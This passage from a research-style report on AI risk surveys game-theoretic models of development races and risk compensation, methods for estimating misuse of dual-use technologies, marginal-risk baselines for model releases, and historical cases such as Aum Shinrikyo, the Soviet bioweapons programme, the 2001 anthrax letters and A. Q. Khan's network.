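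More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about any team's capabilities. If two teams learn that they are nearly level, they also know that a small cut in safety would decide the race. Whether public knowledge is worse than private knowledge depends on the other conditions. In the table, public knowledge is safer when enmity is low, but with two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is 42 per cent if all capabilities are public and 33 per cent if each team knows only its own.

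Later work suggests that this result is fragile, which weakens the case for AI companies to hide their progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races in which luck affects who wins, and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of the research, explains that races are most dangerous with public information only when a small lead is very likely to bring victory. In other races it is safer for rivals to reveal their capabilities, because nobody speeds up from a mistaken belief that they are behind, and even close rivals find that cutting corners isn't worth the danger.

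Emery-Xu and his co-authors also dropped the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. When losers can cause one too, weaker teams take more care, since their choices matter even if they lose. But every team has more reason to rely on the precautions of others, as countries rely on each other to cut carbon emissions. The second effect is stronger, so the overall risk rises.

### Spending safety gains on speed

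If researchers find a cheaper way to make AI safe, a company can keep its performance the same and lower its risk, or it can use some of the saving to build a more capable system. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is a tool for exploring this choice. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built it with Trager, explains the choice through risk compensation, the tendency to take more risk when an activity becomes safer. A driver who wears a seat belt may go a little faster and still be safer overall. A company in a race has a stronger reason to use up its safety margin, because a rival may otherwise overtake it.

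An equation from Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, helps to show when this cancels the benefit:

*s* = *A* × *X*^α ÷ *p*^θ

In this model, *s* is the odds of avoiding a disaster, *X* is the computing power a firm devotes to safety, and *p* is the performance of its system. *A* measures how productive safety work is, α how much safety improves with more computing power, and θ how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

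Suppose the odds of avoiding disaster are 9 to 1, a 10 per cent risk, that θ is 1, and that a breakthrough doubles *A*. If a firm changes nothing else, its odds become 18 to 1 and its risk falls to about 5 per cent. If it also raises performance by half, the odds are 12 to 1 and the risk is nearly 8 per cent. Doubling performance returns the risk to 10 per cent, and tripling it raises the risk to 14 per cent. With spending on safety unchanged, any increase in performance therefore reduces the breakthrough's benefit, but risk rises above its original level only if *p*^θ grows by a larger factor than *A*. If the firm also moves computing power out of safety work, a smaller increase in performance is enough to raise the risk above that level.

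How much of a safety gain companies trade away for performance depends on how much room they have to improve performance. Modeling Cooperation describes a performance boundary, beyond which further gains are too expensive. When safety becomes cheaper, companies well short of the boundary can use the savings to improve performance, and competition may then cancel the whole safety benefit. Companies at the boundary can't do this, so their risk falls. Small advances in safety may therefore do the most good among companies that care little about it, because those companies have already pushed performance as far as they can. Somewhat careful companies still have room to take more risk, so only a large advance is sure to help them.

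In the web app's model, total risk rises above its level before the breakthrough only under restrictive assumptions, which Modeling Cooperation thinks are highly unlikely to hold in practice. The model therefore supports the claim that competition can use up the benefits of safety research much better than the claim that the research backfires. It leaves out a possibility that worried Critch, that a safety method could itself help companies build more capable systems. That would move the boundary outwards and allow some risk compensation even among companies that had already reached it.

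Jensen and colleagues mainly studied the effects of cheaper computing power, which firms can use for safety or performance. If β measures how well performance improves with computing power, cheaper computing makes identical firms less safe if and only if θ is greater than α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a price cut leads each firm to buy four times as much computing power for each purpose, a risk of 10 per cent rises to nearly 14 per cent when θ is 1.5, but falls to about 7 per cent when θ is 0.5. The researchers checked their claims by solving the model for many sets of values, which is good evidence about the model but not a proof.

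They also found that helping the more careful firm can make matters worse. A modest subsidy may lead its rival to cut corners to keep up. A very large one makes disaster unlikely, because the rival can no longer compete and the subsidised firm can concentrate on safety. That result assumes the subsidised firm wants only to win and has no other use for better performance. Such a large subsidy also requires trusting a single company with an overwhelming advantage.

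### The prize and the shared hazard

A developer may hurry to win a prize for arriving early. It may also hurry because others bear part of the danger it creates, which leads it to ignore some of that danger. Gan (2026) tries to separate these two causes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

In Gan's main scenario, three labs pass through a takeoff period, which begins with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to put into making AI more capable. Faster research shortens the period, leaving less time to learn how to make the systems safe. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three. If there is no catastrophe, one lab wins a commercial prize, and a head start improves a lab's chances of winning it.

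Slowing down is worthwhile if an extra month reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the danger, by enough to make up for the delay. For the industry as a whole, the required reduction is equal to the monthly discount rate *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25 per cent. A single lab among *N* requires a much larger one:

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

Each lab counts only its own share of the hazard it adds, one third when there are three labs, so the first term is three times 0.25, or 0.75 per cent. The second term, the effect of the contest, is 7.5 per cent. It depends on κ, the advantage from each month of head start (0.075), and π, the prize's share of the industry's value (one half). A racing lab therefore accepts a month of delay only if the delay cuts the hazard by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times the 0.25 per cent the industry would require if it decided jointly.

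The three racing labs put half their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they finish in 69 months and the probability is 6 per cent. This rule nearly halts capability research, leaving it only 0.06 per cent of computing power. The best rule that delays completion by no more than 12 months reduces the probability only to 47 per cent.

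The contest's share of the gap depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75 per cent to 12, which closes 91 per cent of the gap. If Gan first makes each lab count all the hazard from its own research, the probability falls to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then closes only the remaining 39 per cent of the gap. The contest's average share across the two orders is 65 per cent. The forces reinforce each other because a lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates in effect gives three times as much weight to every benefit of speed.

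Restraint by one lab reduces the risk much less than a rule for all labs. If one lab alone adopts the rule's slow pace, the others reduce their research share only from 50 to 35 per cent. The probability of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the rule.

Requiring more safety work without restricting speed also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, when every lab has to raise the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 per cent to 25, the labs increase capability research from 50 per cent to 75, and the risk falls only from 75 per cent to 54. Adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4 per cent. Gan applies this result to the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. The audits could lower the risk by increasing safety effort, but in the model the accord does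 not slow the race, because each lab still gains as much from speeding up.

Publishing all capability findings immediately would slow the labs as much as the common rule does, because no lab could get ahead and each would bear the full risk of its research. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish reaches foreign competitors. Gan counts only the risk that AI pursues the wrong goals or escapes control, and leaves out misuse.

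All these figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, assumed that racing labs devote half their computing power to research, and then chose a value for κ that would make them do so. The contest's effect looks large partly because Gan assumed that the labs race so hard. With a starting risk of 25 per cent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 per cent of the gap on average, and with a starting risk below about 12 per cent, no value of κ reproduces the assumed race. Each lab also sets its research share once for the whole period, so the labs cannot respond to one another as events unfold. The finding that a common rule does more than one lab's restraint is more credible than any of the percentages.

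### When rivals can respond

Restraint looks more feasible if companies can watch each other and adjust in response. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI, and the leaders of several rival companies soon voiced support. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would voluntarily keep to a safe pace.

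In the model, two firms can race, pause or choose any speed in between, and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold rises steadily as alignment research and institutions improve. If either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Let *g* be the speed at which the threshold rises, as a fraction of the firms' top speed. A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's.

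The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which expresses the danger of racing ahead from the threshold as a constant rate. If this hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level at the threshold cannot sustain a safe pace. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing is not. Between these values, either can happen. With *g* = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

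At a hazard of 0.9, for instance, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can make that happen alone. Fudenberg and Koh calculate that a firm with a small lead earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down while its rival keeps racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. If it expected the rival to slow down after catching up, it would do better to wait. Whether the same two firms end up safe or in danger can therefore depend on what each believes about the other.

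Hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A firm that keeps its new models internal can speed up unnoticed and build a lead that its rival cannot erase. In the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay between developing a model and revealing it is short enough. Armstrong and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about information, but the teams in their model choose once and cannot react to what they learn. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from letting outside evaluators track their internal research.

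Faster progress on safety also makes pacing easier, because a firm gives up less growth by staying within the threshold. Risk compensation has the opposite effect, and which effect is stronger will depend on whether rivals can see and respond to each other's moves. If safety has already fallen far behind, the leading firm in the model never stops racing, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

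*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the size of a potential catastrophe may not deter developers from trying to deploy first. Every competitor would suffer the loss whoever caused it, so it cancels out of the decision about when to deploy. Suppose that deploying an AI carries a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe whoever does it first. Making the catastrophe ten times worse lowers the value of going first and of going second by the same amount, and the first to deploy still gets the prize. This holds only if waiting leaves the risk unchanged. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety improves while developers wait, so a greater hazard encourages restraint.

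*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, they put a larger share of it into speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected payoff. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that dropped out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win. Giving every firm more resources can reduce the risk of catastrophe when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but increases it when there are more.

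Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful than Gan about one firm setting an example. In their model, a firm that credibly commits to caution leads its rivals to slow down too. In Gan's, the response depends on how large the prize is compared with what every surviving lab keeps. With three labs, slight restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is more than three times as large, and speed up if it is less than three times as large. Gan's main scenario is exactly on this boundary, so slight restraint by one lab has no effect on the others.

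### The assumptions that matter most

The value of coming first affects the results more than almost anything else. It is why enmity matters in the Armstrong model, and in Gan's model, halving the strength of the contest reduces the risk from 75 per cent to 49 per cent. In practice, the size of the advantage depends on things that can change, such as how easily customers can switch to a better AI model released six months later.

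The models also depend on disasters hurting people outside the firm responsible. A company that bore all the harm from its mistakes would have good reason to prevent them. The developers in Gan's and Fudenberg and Koh's models count only their own losses, not harm to the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that safe pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of that harm into account. Because Gan's model also leaves it out of the developers' decisions, the 69-month rule suits the labs but may not be best for everyone else.

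Another simplification is that the number of competitors stays fixed. In practice, a slowdown might tempt a new company to enter, and a rule binding three labs would not restrain a fourth in another country. The cost of computing power could also drive companies out. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their model has no entry or exit and suggest adding them.

### When competition rewards safety

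Competition can also make products safer. Jensen and colleagues point out that few people would buy a self-driving car that performed well but was unsafe. In their equation, θ would then be low or even negative, and firms would have little to gain by trading safety for performance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly argues that safety is hard to separate from product quality, and that fierce competition should therefore lead AI companies to invest a good deal in preventing many kinds of accident. For example, an assistant that deletes users' files will soon lose customers and gain a bad reputation.

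The same work finds that companies neglect catastrophic risks, and cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. We would expect this if customers mainly punish failures that they experience themselves. A company can build a reputation for reliability through thousands of small successes and failures, but customers can learn little from it about a disaster that has never happened. Customer pressure is particularly weak against misuse, because the victims are often not the company's customers. For example, someone who pays for programming help gains nothing directly when the model refuses to help a poisoner.

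Liability could give a company a reason to care about such victims. Suppose a disaster is survivable in the two-team race with full enmity and an advantage of 0.2, and the team that causes it must pay damages equal to the prize. Overtaking is then worthwhile for the second team only if its safety level is above 0.5, because below that it expects to pay more than it wins. The leader can therefore raise its safety level to 0.7 without losing the race, which lowers the risk of disaster from 80 per cent to 30 per cent.

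Liability works only if a court can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay. Damages beyond the company's total assets don't affect its decisions, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no court to award them. Rules for risks of that size have to apply before the harm occurs, as a limit on development or a duty to insure. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support such rules because common constraints relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. A company could sincerely want a limit that binds everyone and still keep racing until there is one. Fudenberg and Koh cite critics who suspect that established firms support regulation to protect their profits from newcomers.

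## Estimating how many people would misuse a technology

The harm from misuse is intended, unlike the disasters in the race models, which no developer wants. To estimate it, analysts ask how many people want to do harm, how many of them have the means, and how much damage they would do. There is little or no data on attacks that have rarely or never happened, so analysts break the question into smaller ones and combine the answers.

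### The risk chain

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a series of steps between the intention and the event, with some chance of failure at each. A simplified version, which works for any dual-use technology, multiplies five terms:

expected harm per year = number with access × share who want to do harm × share of those who try × share of those who succeed × harm per success

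The numbers in this table are invented to show how the terms interact:

| | Lone individuals | Groups | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with access | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Want to do harm | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| Try in a given year | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 |
| Succeed | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 2 |
| Deaths per success | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Successful attacks per year | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
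| Expected deaths per year | 1 | 20 | 500 |

Suppose a cheaper version of the technology gives ten times as many individuals and groups access, while the 50 states already had it. Successful attacks rise from 0.08 to 0.35 a year, most of them now by individuals and groups. Expected deaths rise much less, from 521 to 710 a year, and states still cause 70 per cent of them. Wider access therefore greatly increases the number of successful attacks, but deaths depend mainly on the skill and resources of the strongest attackers.

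A better tool could have an even larger effect by raising the success rate of lone individuals. Giving ten times as many of them access would multiply their successful attacks by 10, while raising their success rate from 1 in 1,000 to the states' rate of 1 in 2 would multiply them by 500.

Sandberg and Nelson assumed that there are many weak actors and a few very powerful ones, and that power improves the chance of passing each step. In their model, an attack would probably come from a powerful actor, but weak actors quickly become the more likely source as the number of steps falls. Suppose the success rates in the table come from three equally hard steps. A lone individual with a 10 per cent chance at each step succeeds 1 time in 1,000, and a state with an 80 per cent chance at each succeeds about half the time. Removing one step makes the individual ten times as likely to succeed, but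 the state only 1.25 times as likely. Lone individuals then carry out 0.1 successful attacks a year, more than either groups or states.

When the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one matters most. If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of two steps and a 1 in 1,000 chance of completing a third, a tool that makes the two easy steps certain raises the overall chance of success by less than a quarter. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step towards the most destructive biological weapons is vastly harder than the rest, and that neither biotechnology nor AI makes it easier. If that is right, only well-resourced attackers could build such weapons, and governments should concentrate on detecting large secret programmes instead of restricting access for everyone. The argument doesn't rule out smaller attacks by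 people with fewer resources.

This dispute also affects what scientists can safely publish. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests that if the likely misusers are few and highly skilled, scientists can share a finding that is easy to rediscover, because those people probably know it or will find it anyway. Publishing the same finding can be risky if the misusers are many and unskilled.

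The size of the harm is hard to summarise with an average. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, past studies of chemical and biological terrorism imply that an attack ten times as deadly is only about three times as rare. If nine attacks kill 10 people each, we might expect three that kill 100 each and one that kills 1,000. The largest attack would cause more deaths than all the others combined. The paper calls its extrapolation from this pattern to much larger attacks "naive", and there are no cases at that scale to check it against.

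Multiplication also magnifies small differences. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI on the Deliberate Biological Threat Landscape* (Walsh, 2024) used scores from an OpenAI planning trial as proxies for the chance of success at each of five steps, and assumed that a successful attack would kill 100,000 people. Expected deaths came to 500 without a chatbot and 1,700 with one. Raising the average chance per step from about 35 to 44 per cent is enough to produce that gap, and the trial had found no statistically significant difference. Walsh presented the calculation as theoretical and warned that treating an attack as a chain of steps can oversimplify it. For example, a more dangerous germ may be harder to obtain, and severe illness may bring a stronger public health response, so the chance of success and the size of the harm are not independent.

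### Why skill and motive belong together

Analysts can multiply the terms only if they measure each share among the people who passed the previous stage. Multiplying the number of skilled people from one source by the share of hostile people from another assumes that skill and motive are independent. Suppose a million people include 1,000 with the necessary skill and 100 who want to do harm. If skill and motive are independent, the expected number with both is 0.1. If skilled people are ten times less likely to be hostile, perhaps because they have careers to lose, it is 0.01. But if ten of the 100 hostile people acquire the skill, it is 10.

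Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, allowed for some of this when estimating the chance that a lone attacker or a group of up to five starts an epidemic. The estimate uses three groups, made up of about 150,000 people with laboratory doctorates in biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. Among those able to make a dangerous virus, Righetti assumed that about 0.3 per million doctorate holders would try in a given year, compared with 0.03 per million graduates, or twice that if AI helps the graduates.

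In the main scenario, AI enables another 10 per cent of graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning. The number of people who could do it without being stopped rises elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000. The annual probability of an epidemic rises only sevenfold, from 0.15 per cent to about 1 per cent, because the newly capable people are less inclined to try. Expected annual deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 if nobody adds safeguards.

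These figures are very uncertain. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the probability with AI is 0.15 to 13 per cent. Six specialists and five experienced forecasters gave a median increase from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, but they were estimating inputs for Righetti's model, so their agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Righetti also notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached very different conclusions using similar models.

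Righetti's scenario excludes state weapons programmes and larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attempted anthrax attacks in 1993. *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who think the AI field's focus on lone attackers leaves groups and states "dangerously under-examined". In the invented table, groups and states cause nearly all the expected deaths.

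Past attacks reveal little about how many people want to cause harm, because the record shows only the number of hostile people multiplied by how often each one tries and how often attempts succeed. One successful attack a century could come from 100 hostile people, a tenth of whom try each year, with one attempt in 1,000 succeeding. It could also come from one hostile person who tries once a decade and succeeds one time in ten. If a new tool let anyone who tried succeed half the time, there would be five successful attacks a year in the first case and one every 20 years in the second.

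People who have studied the question disagree about which case is closer to the truth. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how i think about catastrophic biological risk part ii*, argues that bioterrorism is rare mostly because of technical limits, and predicts that many people would be motivated to attempt it if the means became widely available. *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked* argues in effect that AI also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier, so it does not yet give an attacker much more reason to choose biology. Even if that is correct, it is reassuring only about biology, since the same attackers may do more damage by other means.

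### People whom punishment does not deter

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2019 that some people would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Threats of prison or retaliation have little effect on them. They can do only limited damage as long as mass destruction requires a large organisation, but a technology that let one person cause it would remove that limit. Suppose one person in ten million is willing to cause mass destruction and one in a hundred has the means. If willingness and means are unrelated, about eight people in a world of eight billion have both.

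The main weakness of this argument is that it includes no estimate of how many such people there are. Some of them may also lack the patience or skill for a long project. The argument does show that deterrence alone is not enough, and that safeguards must also limit what a determined person can do.

People's willingness to attack may also depend on how much harm they could do. *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* describes people who think human extinction would be good but believe a smaller attack would only cause pointless suffering. Such people are rare, and they would become dangerous only once a small group had a realistic chance of killing everyone. An estimate extrapolated from past terrorism would therefore miss them.

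### Well-meaning people who act alone

Giving more people access to a technology can be dangerous even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. Each member acts only if the step seems good for the world, but anyone can misjudge it, so the most optimistic member decides for the whole group.

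If the step is in fact harmful, and each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of mistaking it for a good one, the chance that somebody takes it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With *p* at 5 per cent, the chance is 23 per cent for five people, 64 per cent for 20 and more than 99 per cent for 100. In an example with larger errors, Bostrom and his co-authors find that the chance reaches about 50 per cent with only four people. Their historical cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released one or two dozen rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many others could have done so. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

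Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should hold back enough to cancel the bias towards action. They can discuss the decision, defer to the group, or consider whether they are too optimistic if everyone else has considered the same step and declined. The same problem occurs in reverse when any one member can block something useful, as with a veto in the UN Security Council.

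The formula's most doubtful assumption is that errors are independent. Twenty laboratories that consult the same experts may be right or wrong together, and the chance that at least one acts would then stay near 5 per cent. Conforming to the majority would not help much in that case, because the majority would share the mistake.

### Three stages of evidence about AI

Some of the terms in the chain can be tested for AI systems. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the evidence into plausibility, performance and observed use. Plausibility means that a system can do the harmful task even once. Red teams can look for this before release, but they may miss an ability that a better prompt or further training could bring out.

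Performance is how well, reliably and cheaply the system does the task compared with other tools. In a 2023 exercise, students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew policymakers' attention, but it showed only that chatbots could plausibly help with misuse, because nobody compared them with a search engine. Later uplift trials made that comparison, and their results were less clear.

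Observed use means real offenders have used the system for the task. Companies can monitor their own services, while journalists and outside investigators can look for misuse of models that anyone can download. This evidence can correct mistaken guesses about motive. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that publishing encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

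Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that much misuse goes undetected and that the hidden cases may differ from the known ones. They also say that real investigations move back and forth between the stages. A more serious limitation is that researchers can apply the framework only to misuses somebody has thought of.

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) extend this objection to AI risk estimates in general. They argue that analysts cannot yet list the events that they should assign probabilities to, and that relying on past experience makes them more likely to overlook new ones. They propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and that insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. A US terrorism insurance programme already asks insurers to estimate their losses from an imagined radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. This procedure would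 lengthen the list of possible harms, but the probabilities would still rest largely on judgement.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, developed a framework for judging the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights, compared with closed models and older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists its six steps. To apply them to voice-cloning fraud, an analyst would specify who the fraudsters are and how they work, estimate how much of this fraud happens without open models, and examine how well banks already stop it. The analyst would then look for evidence of how much fraud the release adds, judge how hard the added fraud would be to defend against, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions.

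Kapoor and his co-authors applied the framework to studies of seven kinds of misuse, including scams, cyberattacks and biological weapons, and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. They think this helps explain why the debate was so contentious, since the studies covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) finds that most evaluations still do not compare models systematically with existing tools.

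The main objection to marginal risk is that small increases can add up. Suppose a developer may release a model if it raises the risk of misuse by no more than 10 per cent over the previous model. After ten releases that each add the full 10 per cent, the risk is 2.6 times its original level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that such exponential growth is especially serious for open models, because a developer cannot withdraw weights once people have copied them.

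Developers also use different baselines. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that they compare new models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's own last model and competitors' models. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can use the other's as its baseline and truthfully report that it added almost no risk. European transport regulation has a stricter rule that a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art.

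A fixed baseline would show the cumulative rise. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk without language models, using historical frequencies and expert judgement, and then estimates what the models add. The tenth release in the example would then show an increase of about 160 per cent instead of 10. But the risk without language models becomes harder to estimate as attackers and defenders come to rely on them. Even a sound comparison made at release can go out of date, because users of an open model can later remove its safeguards or improve its abilities.

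## Earlier cases of biological, chemical and nuclear misuse

Analysts who estimate the risk of misuse have only a handful of past cases to learn from. The four with fairly full records concern a Japanese cult, a secret Soviet weapons programme, poisoned letters in the United States and a Pakistani metallurgist's smuggling network.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo began as a Tokyo yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, first taught that he and his followers could avert an apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. In March 1995, members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. That attack and one in Matsumoto the year before killed 20 people and made thousands ill. The cult also tried several times to spread biological agents, apparently without harming anyone.

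*Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), by Yuki, Hough and colleagues, draws on interviews and correspondence with former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led the research. Japanese investigators had shown little interest in the cult's biological programme because it had produced no casualties.

*Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, by Bleek, describes how the cult's violence escalated gradually. In late 1988 a follower accidentally drowned during a ritual, and Asahara had the body burned to avoid attention from the authorities. When the dead man's best friend tried to leave the cult, members killed him. They later murdered a lawyer who represented members' families, along with his wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime weakened the inner circle's inhibitions and made it harder to leave, because everyone in it was now implicated. The cult turned to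 mass attacks after spending millions of dollars on the 1990 parliamentary elections and winning hardly any votes.

About a dozen people in the inner circle did the most important work and carried out the attacks. Ordinary members staffed the production sites, often probably without knowing what they were making. Relying on such a small inner circle kept the programme secret but deprived it of other people's skills. The head of the biological work had trained in a neighbouring field and lacked practical experience with the organisms he was trying to grow. Leaders also exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara, according to *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), a news report carried by CNAS, the think tank that published the study. In that report, Danzig said that biology takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe.

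The police had several chances to intervene. In 1993 neighbours complained about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, and officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. Strict laws protected religious organisations, and no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. But when officers arrested three leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. Wittes (2011), in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, reprints the CNAS study's conclusion that even occasional or merely expected police action greatly disrupted the programmes.

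Bleek thinks that if the cult had overcome the obstacle that stopped its attempt at biological weapons, several others would probably have stopped it. He attributes the failure as much to the cult's bungling as to the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might do better. Because the cult kept trying after repeated failures and accidents, Danzig's team advised treating a terrorist group's failures as a warning.

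### The Soviet programme after 1972

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling biological weapons. It then expanded its own programme. Much of the new work took place at Biopreparat, a network of outwardly civilian institutes that employed tens of thousands of people and also made vaccines and other medical products. The disguise worked because the laboratories, equipment and skills also had legitimate uses. The convention did not provide for inspections and in practice relied on governments to keep their word.

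Soviet leaders wanted a military advantage and mistrusted their main rival. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, recalled that he and his colleagues had not believed the Americans when they truthfully announced the end of their own biological weapons programme. As in some of the race models, a mistaken belief about a competitor helped to sustain a dangerous project.

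In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Foreign governments learned the scale of the Soviet Union's nominally civilian biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention.

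Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, spent two years doing fieldwork on the Soviet bioweapons programme in Kazakhstan and interviewed former participants for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). Four reviewers debated the book with her in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, by Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016). She argues there that by the 1960s the Soviet programme had achieved about as much as the American one, although it had started 20 years earlier. It received enormous resources in its last two decades but, by her account, still failed to produce weapons based on genetically engineered agents.

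She attributes this largely to how the state ran the programme. The KGB, the Communist Party and the state-controlled trade unions had representatives in every facility and interfered in scientific questions. Distance, secrecy and rivalry separated the institutes, and some staff falsified results. The programme did develop several weapons from well-known diseases. She credits this partly to the country's older scientific traditions and partly to a few directors who worked around the system, though their methods rarely spread to other institutes.

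### The anthrax letters of 2001

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI first focused on Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist whom it never charged. The government paid him a settlement worth about 5.8 million dollars in 2008. By then investigators suspected Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades developing anthrax vaccines at the Army's infectious disease institute in Maryland. Ivins had helped the FBI analyse evidence early in the investigation. He killed himself in July 2008 while prosecutors were preparing charges. In 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

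Investigators thought that Ivins feared his vaccine programme would fail and that he expected an attack to revive demand for the vaccine. They also cited his mental illness, his late nights alone in the laboratory at the relevant times and a genetic link between the anthrax in the letters and a flask in his charge. More than a hundred other people had had access to material from the flask, but the FBI said it had investigated and excluded them.

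No court tested this evidence. At the FBI's request, a National Academies committee reviewed the scientific part and reported in 2011 that the genetic findings were consistent with the flask being the source but did not prove it. The committee concluded that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. It did not consider the other evidence or judge whether Ivins was guilty. The Justice Department answered that its case had never rested on science alone. It is therefore reasonable to treat the letters as a probable insider attack, with some doubt about who the insider was.

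A separate panel of psychiatrists and other specialists examined Ivins's medical records and found that his history should have disqualified him from a security clearance. As with the Germanwings co-pilot, the institution trusted an employee whose illness it had not properly followed up. After the attacks, the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on biological defence, including new high-security laboratories that gave more people the kind of access the FBI believed Ivins had abused.

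### A. Q. Khan's supply network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch engineering firm in 1972. The firm did work for Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. The same process, taken further, produces material for bombs. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Khan offered his help to Pakistan's prime minister, and at the end of 1975 he went home with stolen designs and knowledge of Urenco's suppliers. Frits Veerman, a Dutch colleague who had told managers that he suspected Khan of spying, later lost his job.

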